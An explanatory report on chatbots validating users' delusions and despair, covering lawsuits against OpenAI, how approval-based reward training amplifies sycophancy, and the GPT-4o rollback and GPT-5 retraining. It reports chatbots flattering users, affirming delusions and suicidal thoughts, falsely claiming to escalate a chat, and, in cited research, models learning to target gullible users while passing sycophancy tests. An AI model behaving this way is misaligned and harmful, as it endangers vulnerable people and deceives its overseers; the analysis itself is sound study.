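# Chatbot mental-health safeguards and the causes of validation failures

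## What is a validation failure, and what might cause it?

Chatbots are programs that answer messages in fluent, conversational prose. ChatGPT, the best known, had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). People use it to search, write and program, and to ask for advice about a marriage, a diagnosis or a bad night. Some are in acute crisis when they write, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025).

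A validation failure is a chatbot reply that affirms a delusion, hopelessness or a dangerous plan when a careful person would question it or get help. A reply can be warm without being a validation failure, such as one that kindly tells a frightened man that his neighbours are probably not watching him. Validation failure overlaps with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest, but either can occur without the other. Praising a bad poem is sycophantic but rarely harmful. A chatbot can also reinforce a dangerous belief without flattering the user. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says, after two nights without sleep, that he is invincible and can drive around the clock. The company conceded that ChatGPT might take this for play and reinforce the idea simply by exploring it with curiosity.

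### Two alleged cases

Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old in Ontario who had founded a recruiting business, is suing OpenAI over a delusion. The following account consists of allegations from his *Amended Complaint* (2025). In May 2025, after about two years of using ChatGPT for emails and recipes, Brooks asked it to explain pi. The conversation moved to physics, and he remarked that current methods seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Over the next weeks, it helped him build a theory in which numbers change over time, named it "chronoarithmics" and claimed that the theory could break the encryption that protects payments.

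Brooks asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and each time it reassured him. When he asked whether he sounded delusional, the answer began "Not even remotely crazy". When he said that his brother suspected mania, ChatGPT replied, "You're not manic. You're not delusional." He spent over 300 hours in the chat in 21 days and, with its help, wrote to security agencies in the United States and Canada. He stopped believing in the discoveries after he described them to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that they were true at "approaching 0%".

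The other form, affirmed despair, is less obvious in a transcript. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that when he wrote that life was meaningless, ChatGPT told him the mindset "makes sense in its own dark way". In late autumn 2024, he asked whether he had a mental illness and confided that the thought of suicide calmed him. His parents allege that ChatGPT treated the thought as a common source of comfort, whereas a trusted person might have shown concern and urged him to see a professional.

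The Raines blame ChatGPT's design, including its persistent memory, its heightened sycophancy, and a change to OpenAI's instructions in May 2024. They say the change replaced a flat refusal to discuss self-harm with a direction to help users "feel heard and understood". They allege that by April 2025 their son's use had grown from a few dozen chats a day to more than 300.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. As Thubron reported in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company attributed the harm to misuse and unauthorised use and said its terms forbid asking for advice about self-harm. It also argued that the complaint quotes the chat logs selectively. It says Adam told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at age 11, that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help, and that a higher dose of medication had made his depression worse. The logs are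 under seal, so outsiders cannot check either side's selection. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the response "disturbing" and said Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

The argument from the terms of service is irrelevant to the question of cause, since a contract clause does not change what a model replies. The claim about earlier suicidal thoughts is relevant, but the replies would still need explaining, because a reply that affirms despair is a validation failure even when the person is already ill.

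OpenAI first responded to the seven lawsuits filed in California courts in November 2025, including Brooks's, by calling the situations "incredibly heartbreaking" and saying it was reviewing the filings (Fortune, 2025). In its February 2026 update, OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgement, saying that initial filings often leave out important circumstances.

A California court has since gathered both suits and ten others into one proceeding, after a motion dated 14 November 2025 and a hearing on 30 January 2026, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) names Raine and Brooks among the cases. By 1 December 2026 there were 33 cases, all before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco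 Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The Lebanese family alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death in conversations about Stoic philosophy with their 15-year-old son, Mathias Habib, who died in April 2026. If the chat logs support the allegation, a failure much like the one the Raines describe happened after OpenAI had introduced all of its 2025 safeguards, though one case cannot show how often that happens.

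The central legal question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, because strict product liability covers only products. OpenAI calls it a service. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a parallel case against the maker of Character.AI, the court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

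### How a company makes a chatbot

The proposed causes enter at different points in a chatbot's making, so the stages come first.

A chatbot is built on a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the company has the model repeatedly predict the next word fragment in an enormous quantity of text. After each error, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the right fragment a little more likely. The resulting model is not yet an assistant, but it can plausibly continue almost any text, including a chemistry lecture, a support forum thread or a conspiracy pamphlet, in the style of the original.

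Developers narrow this by fine-tuning the model on example conversations with the replies they would like it to give. The model is still predicting text, but the text is now always a user's message followed by a helpful answer, and the model learns the manner of those answers as well as their content.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a message, each reply receives a score, called a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The score can come from people who compare replies, a second model that imitates those people, the thumbs-up button in the product, or a checklist written by doctors. A slight preference in the scores can become a strong tendency in the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters compare two replies to a grand but shaky idea and prefer the flattering one 60 times in 100. Because training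 keeps favouring whatever scores higher, the model may end up flattering almost every time unless something limits the effect. The same process would teach the model to ask questions if questions scored higher.

Safety behaviour comes largely from training too. OpenAI says that since early 2023 it has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy. It also trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help (the 988 hotline in the United States and Samaritans in the United Kingdom).

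In deployment, the finished model becomes part of a product. The company places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before every conversation. Memory software stores facts about the user and material from past chats, and inserts some of it into the text the model reads. Classifiers, which automatically sort messages or conversations into categories such as risky and not risky, can block a reply before the user sees it. A router may choose which of several models answers.

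A chatbot's parameters normally stay fixed during a conversation, so its information about a user comes from the text it is given: the system prompt, inserted memories, and the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If message 40 calls a theory revolutionary, the chatbot generates message 41 as the continuation of a conversation that already describes the theory that way.

### Seven proposed causes

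In rough order of stage, these are the candidates.

- *Learned supportive style* comes from pretraining and fine-tuning. Support forums, advice columns and example replies contain a great deal of warm, affirming talk, and the model reproduces it. With a delusional user, "your feelings make sense" slides easily into "your belief makes sense".
- *Approval reward* belongs to reinforcement learning. If the score follows what users or raters like, and they like agreement, training teaches the model to agree. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) concedes one such episode, an update that made the model "too agreeable".
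- *Missed risk* can arise in training or in the classifiers at deployment. The model or the classifier does not recognise signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal intent, as with the sleepless driver. OpenAI has also reported classifiers that underestimated how severe a message was and let through content they should have blocked.
- *Long-conversation drift* appears at deployment. Safe behaviour weakens as a conversation grows and the model builds on its own earlier replies, a weakness that OpenAI admitted in August 2025.
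- *Memory carry-over* also appears at deployment. Stored facts and past chats bring a user's beliefs into new conversations, so that a fresh chat is not really fresh. Brooks alleges that the feature, on by default, served to deepen dependency and lengthen sessions, as Canadian Lawyer's *Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI* reports.
- *Retention incentive* sits in the company and can influence every stage. A company gains when users return often, and so favours models and features that bring them back. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its goal is not to hold users' attention, and in the same post that it watches whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign of usefulness.
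- *Prior vulnerability* precedes the first message. It is the illness, isolation or crisis that the user brings to the chatbot. It cannot make a model affirm anything, but it affects which messages the model receives and how much damage a bad reply does.

These causes can act together, and some contribute to others. A company with an incentive to retain users may choose a reward signal that tracks approval. The resulting model agrees a little too readily in its first reply, and that reply then contributes to drift as the conversation continues.

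The weight each cause deserves is disputed, and both sides in court have an obvious interest in the answer. The plaintiffs stress sycophancy, memory and the retention incentive, which are design choices for which a company could be liable. In its defence in the Raine case, OpenAI stresses prior vulnerability and misuse. Its blog posts are more useful than its court filings because in them the company makes concessions that don't help its legal case, including missed risk, drift and at least one period of excessive agreeableness.

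The Brooks case shows why the dispute is hard to settle from transcripts. Gemini gave the opposite verdict from ChatGPT on the same theory, but at least three things differed between the two chatbots. Gemini was a different model with different training, it didn't have the preceding three weeks of conversation, and it had no access to Brooks's earlier chats with ChatGPT. His story fits approval reward, drift or memory carry-over about equally well. It fits the simplest version of missed risk less well, since Brooks himself used the words "delusional" and "mania" and ChatGPT's replies argued against both. ChatGPT may still have failed to recognize what those words meant in his situation.

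Brooks's trouble began in May 2025, after OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing its faulty April update, so that update cannot be the only cause of validation failures unless the withdrawal was incomplete. The Raines say their son first received troubling replies in late 2024, before both the update and the expanded memory feature that OpenAI released in April 2025.

ChatGPT's own explanation is very weak evidence of what caused the failure. After Brooks confronted it, the chatbot eventually wrote that it had "reinforced a narrative that felt airtight", which his lawyers present as an acknowledgement of manipulation. But a model cannot reliably identify the causes of its earlier replies, and one that tends to agree with users will tend to agree with their accusations too. Brooks also alleges that, in the same exchanges, ChatGPT falsely told him it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI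 for review.

### A test for safeguards

Nobody can yet say how much each cause contributes to validation failures, so we have to assess each safeguard against one cause at a time. To do this, we imagine a chatbot with only that flaw and ask whether adding the safeguard would make it affirm users' delusions and despair less often.

A safeguard can help in four different ways. Approval reward makes a convenient example:

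1. It may remove the cause. The company stops giving higher scores to replies because users liked them.
2. It may counteract the cause in the reply. A system prompt tells the model to question grandiose claims; the trained pull towards agreement is still there, and the instruction works against it.
3. It may limit exposure. The model agrees as readily as before, but the user spends less time with it or cannot use it at all.
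4. It may respond after the harm has begun. Escalation, which means directing a user in crisis to a human or alerting a human about the user, belongs here.

The test is a poor fit for the fourth effect. An alert to a parent may save a life without changing the chatbot's reply, so a safeguard can fail the test and still be worth having. The test is also a poor fit for prior vulnerability, which causes no validation failures on its own if the chatbot is otherwise sound. A safeguard aimed at prior vulnerability is better judged by whether it keeps vulnerable people away from bad replies or gets them help.

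A hypothetical safeguard that closes every chatbot conversation after 30 messages would affect the sleepless driver differently depending on the cause of the failure. If missed risk is the only cause, the limit does nothing, because the model treats his opening claim that he is invincible as play and goes along with it in the first reply. If long-conversation drift is the only cause, the early replies tell him to sleep, and the safeguard passes because it ends the conversation hundreds of messages before the bad replies would appear. If memory carry-over is the only cause, the limit might backfire, because each closed conversation sends him into a new one that starts with his claim already in memory.

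The answers are predictions, so where someone has measured what a safeguard did, the measurement takes precedence. The test is also of little use for combinations of causes. If drift builds on small early agreements, a message limit might do more against approval reward and drift together than its effect on each alone would suggest.

### The safeguards of 2025

- April 2025: OpenAI withdrew the update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable.
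- August 2025: OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions.
- September 2025: OpenAI began to move sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.
- September 2025: OpenAI introduced parental controls for teenagers' accounts.
- October 2025: OpenAI announced that it had retrained GPT-5, by then ChatGPT's default model, with clinicians' help.
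- November 2025: Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, ended open-ended chat for minors.

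## Did undoing the April 2025 update remove the reward for pleasing users?

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished on Friday. Over the weekend it monitored early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday it concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

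OpenAI admitted in its 2 May 2025 post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, that besides flattering people, the new version had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that ChatGPT applauded acute psychotic episodes in one experiment.

OpenAI's rollback removed a recently added reward for pleasing users, but an older one remained because the company had also trained the restored version partly on what users liked.

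### How the update tipped the balance

OpenAI combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (its published rules for model behavior), and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company called this an early assessment and did not say how it weighted the signals.

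An example with invented numbers shows how such a shift can work. A user claims to have found an error in physics that every expert has missed. One possible reply questions the claim and the other validates it. Training scores each reply as

total = (1 − *w*) × primary reward + *w* × approval,

where *w* is the weight on approval.

| Reply | Primary reward | Approval | Total at *w* = 0.1 | Total at *w* = 0.5 |
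|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Validating | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

The two replies score equally at *w* = 0.25. Training favours the questioning reply at lower weights, even though users like it much less. At higher weights it favours validation, although the primary reward is still higher for the questioning reply and nobody at the company decided that validation was good.

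The approval weight at which validation wins depends on how clearly the primary reward separates the two replies. If the user's claim is harder to check, the primary reward might give 0.70 to the questioning reply and 0.65 to the validating one. With the same approval scores as before, validation would then win at any weight above about 0.08. A company that cut the weight from 0.5 to 0.1 would make the questioning reply win in the first conversation but not in the second. Conversations about despair, or about a persecution that nobody can disprove, probably resemble the second conversation more often than maths questions do.

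Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how far a gap in reward moves a model. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In their idealised version of training, the finished model gives reply *y* to message *x* with probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here π_base is the model before this stage, *r* is the reward, and β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose β = 10 and the model starts out giving each of the two replies in the table half the time (these numbers are also invented). With approval at 0.5, the validating reply leads by 0.20, so its odds grow by a factor of *e*² ≈ 7.4 and the model gives it 88% of the time after training. With approval at 0.1, the validating reply trails by 0.12 and its share falls to 23%.

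The formula multiplies the probabilities the model gave to responses before this stage, so if the model almost never validated grand claims, the reward has little to amplify. The effect of rewarding approval therefore depends on the supportive style the model has already learned, which produces the warm affirmations that the reward then favours. Real training only approximates the formula, but the direction of the effect should hold as long as the reward favours agreement, which depends on the people who click the feedback buttons.

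### Do people reward agreement?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which reports experiments with 2,405 people. Some participants imagined themselves in a quarrel where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or faulted their behaviour. Another 800 discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a model set up to either endorse or fault them. Participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return to the endorsing model. In the live chat, endorsement also left them 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They often described the endorsing models as "objective" or "fair", so their high ratings may have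 been sincere.

Cheng and colleagues' experiments involved ordinary quarrels among adults in the United States, which are very different from psychosis. They also compared endorsement only with disapproval. A questioning reply that neither endorses nor scolds might lose fewer points than the disapproving replies did, so the experiments may overstate the penalty for a tactful model.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for the same preference in actual training data. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 label each pair for 23 features, such as whether one reply was more truthful or more empathetic, and fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the workers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently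 among the most predictive. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being picked by more than about 6 percentage points, and the workers also favored truthful replies.

The best objection to this line of research is that agreement is often correct. If a user says something true, the better reply will usually agree, so a study that counts all agreement as sycophancy will mislabel sound judgements. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tried to separate sycophancy from justified agreement by having a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid before it graded how far the replies agreed. Using 41,783 examples from three preference datasets, they measured how much more often the preferred reply was the more validating one than the less validating one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points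 in HH-RLHF; 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers; and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collects judgements from annotators in five countries. In most comparisons from Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, the replies tied on validation. Much of the preference for validation appeared where the user was right.

That weakens the claim that raters everywhere teach models to flatter, but it is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up button didn't reward flattery. Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena is the closest to ChatGPT's buttons, since real users there judge answers to their own messages. On invalid claims about morals and relationships, the gap in favor of validation was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly preferred to see the user corrected. The Arena gap also grew with the stakes,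 from 7.8 points in low-stakes exchanges to 16.3 in high-stakes ones, and across the data the preference for validation was stronger when the user seemed closed to disagreement. Both conditions apply to a man who is certain of his discovery and has staked his savings on it.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training rewards agreement more when the person who wrote the message also rates the answer. They reason that raters who share a user's misconception will prefer a reply that agrees with it, and that the user is the person most likely to share it. They haven't tested this, but a thumbs-up in ChatGPT does come from the user who wrote the message.

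The researchers tested whether existing reward models, which stand in for human raters, score replies higher for agreeing with a user's error. They added a user's wrong belief to each of a set of factual questions, generated 64 replies that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and keep the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, agreement with the user's error rose on the questions where endorsing replies had scored higher and fell on the rest, which were the majority. This fits an update that looks good on average and goes badly wrong for some people.

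In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In the therapy setting, users confided an urge such as drug use or theft and gave a thumbs-up if the model supported it. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging these urges. The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users reward such replies, and gave those users backgrounds that hinted at gullibility or overdependence on the chatbot. The model learned to pick them out and encourage their urges while giving nearly everyone else sound advice. Because another language model played the users, the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would reward this encouragement, but it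 does show that a model can learn the behavior even when few users reward it.

### What the rollback restored

OpenAI's two accounts leave some doubt about how new it was in April to train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the post-mortem, described this feedback as a regular part of how OpenAI teaches its models, and said that this time the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The post-mortem called the thumbs data an additional signal that the update had introduced. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary that shares the post-mortem's title, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed not to have used the data this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years.

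Perhaps earlier versions learned indirectly from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update turned those ratings into a direct reward. Either way, user approval was already part of the training. OpenAI lists "do users like them" among the questions behind its reward signals in general. If the primary signal had been holding sycophancy in check, something else must have been increasing it before April. OpenAI's staff had also been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

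If a chatbot's only flaw came from being rewarded for user approval, going back to the earlier version would reduce that flaw, and the chatbot would validate fewer delusions than it did on 26 April. It might still validate delusions that the primary reward doesn't clearly distinguish from reasonable claims. The Sunday-night change to the system prompt had only counteracted the flaw in each reply.

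OpenAI also promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily when it collects feedback. That would help when a user enjoys a flattering answer but soon regrets it. It would help less with delusions, because a deluded user can stay satisfied for a long time. Allan Brooks, by his own account, believed in his discoveries for about three weeks.

Two more lawsuits, whose allegations no court has tested, bear on whether the restored model was safe. Kristie Carrier is suing over the death of her daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal. According to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, the complaint alleges that Alice expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times between January 2024 and her death on 2 July 2025. The earliest instances came before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and the latest came in the weeks before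 she died, about two months after the rollback. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT validated her suicidal thoughts and urged her to keep talking to it instead of to the people around her.

The other suit concerns a 53-year-old entrepreneur who, after months with GPT-4o, believed he had found a cure for sleep apnoea and that powerful forces were watching him. His former partner alleges that ChatGPT fed both beliefs. In July 2025 she told him to stop using it and get professional help. He went back to ChatGPT, which told him he had the highest level of mental health, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*.

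Validation failures may well have become rarer after 29 April, but such cases can't show whether they did, because lawyers select cases in which someone came to harm. Like Brooks's case, they also don't separate the effect of rewarding approval from other causes. If the chat logs support the allegations, though, the version that OpenAI restored could still fail in the way that had made the update notorious.

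### Would the promised checks have caught it?

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares them with everyone else. But some expert testers, whose job was to chat with the model and form an impression, said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its launch tests measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the evaluation and A/B test results, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Willison considered this decision the biggest mistake of the episode.

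More fundamentally, the A/B test was a poor check because it measured whether users were pleased. OpenAI judged it by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns, and it had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings. A model that has learned to please people too well will do well on such a test, and its results may look better as the problem gets worse. Averages can also hide harm to a small group. If the update had harmed 2% of users and mildly pleased the rest, as in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, the test would have favoured release.

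After the rollback, OpenAI promised to consider blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality and reliability, even when the A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is a tester's impression. It was adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, consider trial releases for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

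The first promise addresses the actual mistake, because it lets testers' unease outweigh favourable metrics. It is less clear whether it would have stopped the April update, since "slightly off" is a mild complaint and OpenAI set no threshold for how much unease should block a launch. The company still makes that decision itself, under the same commercial pressures as before.

A sycophancy evaluation would probably have caught a model as effusive as April's, but subtler cases are harder to detect. The manipulative models that Williams and colleagues trained often scored little or no worse than the original model on standard sycophancy tests. Mixing ordinary safety training into the process improved the models' results on safety tests but left most of the harmful behaviour in place. An evaluation for validation failures would have to include users who resemble the vulnerable minority and distinguish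 warranted from unwarranted agreement, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried to do.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI has kept the most important of these promises. The company could hold back a model for being too agreeable without disclosing it, and its post-mortem provided for no independent check. Tests of later models can show whether they flatter less than GPT-4o did, but not whether a blocked launch was the reason.

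OpenAI's promises do not include ending the use of approval in training. One more direct remedy, proposed by Shapira and colleagues, is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that prevents training from making the model more sycophantic than it was before. In the invented example, where the validating reply led by 0.20 at the higher weight, a penalty of 0.20 would be enough. Training would then need a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs. People often imply their beliefs without stating them, and a model trained against a faulty detector may learn to exploit its mistakes.

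Replacing users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with an automated judge wouldn't necessarily help either, because a judge told to value support can also end up rewarding agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with judges whose scoring rules emphasised values such as supportiveness, empathy or social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, it agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with rules that played down the same values. The effect is small, and the researchers deliberately chose values likely to cause problems. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

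### GPT-4o after the rollback

GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT until August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. After strong objections from users, the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some users had become attached to it. Others, OpenAI said, wanted more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The Decoder reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said some users really loved the model and that it was also "causing some users harm that they really didn't want". He promised at the time to keep it available to paying adults.

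The promise did not last long. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. One reason it gave was that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. The Decoder noted that this could still be hundreds of thousands of people, some of whom considered themselves to be in romantic relationships with the chatbot. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, one of which called for Altman's retirement instead.

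Retiring GPT-4o did more to end exposure to the model than the rollback had, though it came more than nine months later. OpenAI didn't present the retirement as a safety measure, and didn't mention sycophancy or the April update in its announcement. It explained that the newer models now offered what GPT-4o's admirers had asked for. Their feedback had "directly shaped GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2", which had more personality and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. The company also promised to work on "overly cautious or preachy responses".

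Here users' approval shaped the models without a reward signal, when OpenAI built more of what subscribers said they missed. That doesn't have to bring the sycophancy back, because a warm reply can still disagree. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of replies separately from their content. A friendly tone made no significant difference to how far people's judgement shifted, but it mattered whether the reply endorsed them. It may still be hard to train a model to be warm without also making it somewhat sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training language models to be warmer could make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

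OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that when the company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, it kept the model available through its API, which lets developers build OpenAI's models into their own software. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were already building their own versions of the chatbot before the shutdown.

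## What did retraining GPT-5 with clinicians change?

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners had helped with the research, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that replies falling short of its own standard had become 65 to 80% less common. The retraining very probably reduced validation failures, but by how much is far less certain than these figures suggest. The models that replaced GPT-5 have kept the gains unevenly.

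### How the retraining worked

OpenAI says it defined the possible harms, began to measure them, had outside experts review the definitions, changed the model and the product, and then measured again. Most of this work relied on what the company calls taxonomies, detailed guides to what a sensitive conversation looks like and which replies are good or bad. The mental health taxonomy covers psychosis and mania as well as milder signs such as an isolated delusion. Another, on emotional reliance, distinguishes healthy use from an exclusive attachment to the chatbot that interferes with the user's relationships, obligations or well-being.

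The clinicians came from a network of nearly 300 that OpenAI had built, whose members had practised in 60 countries. Some wrote ideal replies to messages about mental health, and some rated the safety of replies from different models, analysed replies or advised on the approach. One person could do several of these jobs. OpenAI says that it then "post-trained" the model (trained it further after pretraining), but doesn't say exactly how. The ideal replies would naturally serve as examples for fine-tuning, and the taxonomies as marking schemes for reinforcement learning.

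This method assumes that two of the proposed causes are at work. Teaching a model the signs of mania makes sense if the model had been missing them. If missed risk were its only flaw, it would improve wherever the taxonomy described the signs well enough. It might learn that two nights without sleep and a feeling of invincibility together suggest mania. Training it on ideal replies written by clinicians makes sense if it had picked up a supportive style that affirms too readily, because those replies show how to comfort a frightened person without agreeing with him.

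Approval reward is a harder case because OpenAI did not say that it had stopped rewarding replies that users like. The retraining could still counteract that reward. In the invented example of a claim that is hard to check, the validating reply had the higher total score once approval had a weight of about 0.08. If a marking scheme for delusions raised the questioning reply's primary score to 0.9 and lowered the validating reply's to 0.2, with the same approval scores, the validating reply would come out ahead only above a weight of about 0.54. Approval would still favour agreement, however, so a later model trained with a different mix of rewards could learn to validate delusions again.

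### Three sets of results

OpenAI measured the update in three ways. An automated grader, a language model, checked replies in difficult test conversations against the company's policies. Clinicians compared the new model's replies with GPT-4o's. The company estimated how often replies in real use fell short of the taxonomies. The reduction below in failures found by the automated grader is calculated from the published compliance rates.

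| Domain | Automated compliance, 15 August to 3 October | Cut in automated failures | Clinicians: fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o | Estimated reduction in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania | 27% to 92% | 89% | 39% (n = 677) | 65% |
| Suicide, self-harm | 77% to 91% | 61% | 52% (n = 630) | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 94% | 42% (n = 507) | about 80% |

The 89% and 39% figures for psychosis have different baselines, so they are not high and low estimates of the same improvement. The automated comparison starts from the GPT-5 of 15 August, and the clinicians' comparison starts from GPT-4o.

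The clinicians probably rejected many replies that the grader would have passed, or read quite different conversations. If they had applied the grader's standard to similar conversations and also rejected 8% of the October model's replies, a 39% reduction would mean that GPT-4o had failed only about 13% of the time, while the GPT-5 that replaced it failed 73% of the time. GPT-4o would then have been by far the safer of the two, which is hard to believe given its record of sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish the share of replies the clinicians rejected. If they rejected half of GPT-4o's, a 39% reduction would still leave about 30% of the October model's replies undesired.

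Disagreement among the clinicians could explain part of the gap. They reached the same verdict on a reply only 71 to 77% of the time, about the rate expected if each clinician misjudged 15% of replies at random. Random errors make the difference between two models look smaller. At this error rate, a true fall in failures from 73% to 8% would look like a fall from 66% to 21%, a cut of 69% rather than 89%. So the clinicians' figures may understate the improvement, but rating errors of this size would not make an 89% cut look like 39%. The disagreement is also not all error, as some clinicians may have wanted a firmer challenge to a delusion than others did.

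OpenAI also chose hard test cases, and said that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI built the tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. (A system card is the safety report that a company publishes with a model.) Choosing cases this way lowers the older model's score. Suppose two equally good models each fail in 10 out of 100 conversations, and five of those conversations are the same for both. A test made up of the first model's 10 failures would give the first model a score of 0% and the second 50%.

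The selection could explain a score of 92% only if the October model's failures were almost unrelated to the August model's, which is unlikely for two versions of GPT-5. But it probably does exaggerate the gain. The reductions in failures on the automated tests are largest for psychosis and emotional reliance, where the tests were new, and smallest for self-harm, where OpenAI had been training and testing its models for longer.

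The test conversations are typically very long, and their earlier turns contain bad replies from past models, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). The August model's score of 27% therefore means that it usually failed to change course after an earlier model had replied badly, not that it would have affirmed 73% of delusions in a fresh chat. These test conditions are closer to Allan Brooks's situation in his third week than in his first conversation about pi.

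OpenAI also wrote the taxonomies that it used both to train the model and to grade it. A model can learn to include what a grader looks for, such as a hotline number or a sentence about seeing friends, without becoming equally good at what the taxonomies leave out. The clinicians' verdicts are less exposed to this problem, but they are not fully independent. The raters came from the group that had advised on the work and written ideal replies, and OpenAI does not say whether it kept the rating separate from those earlier tasks.

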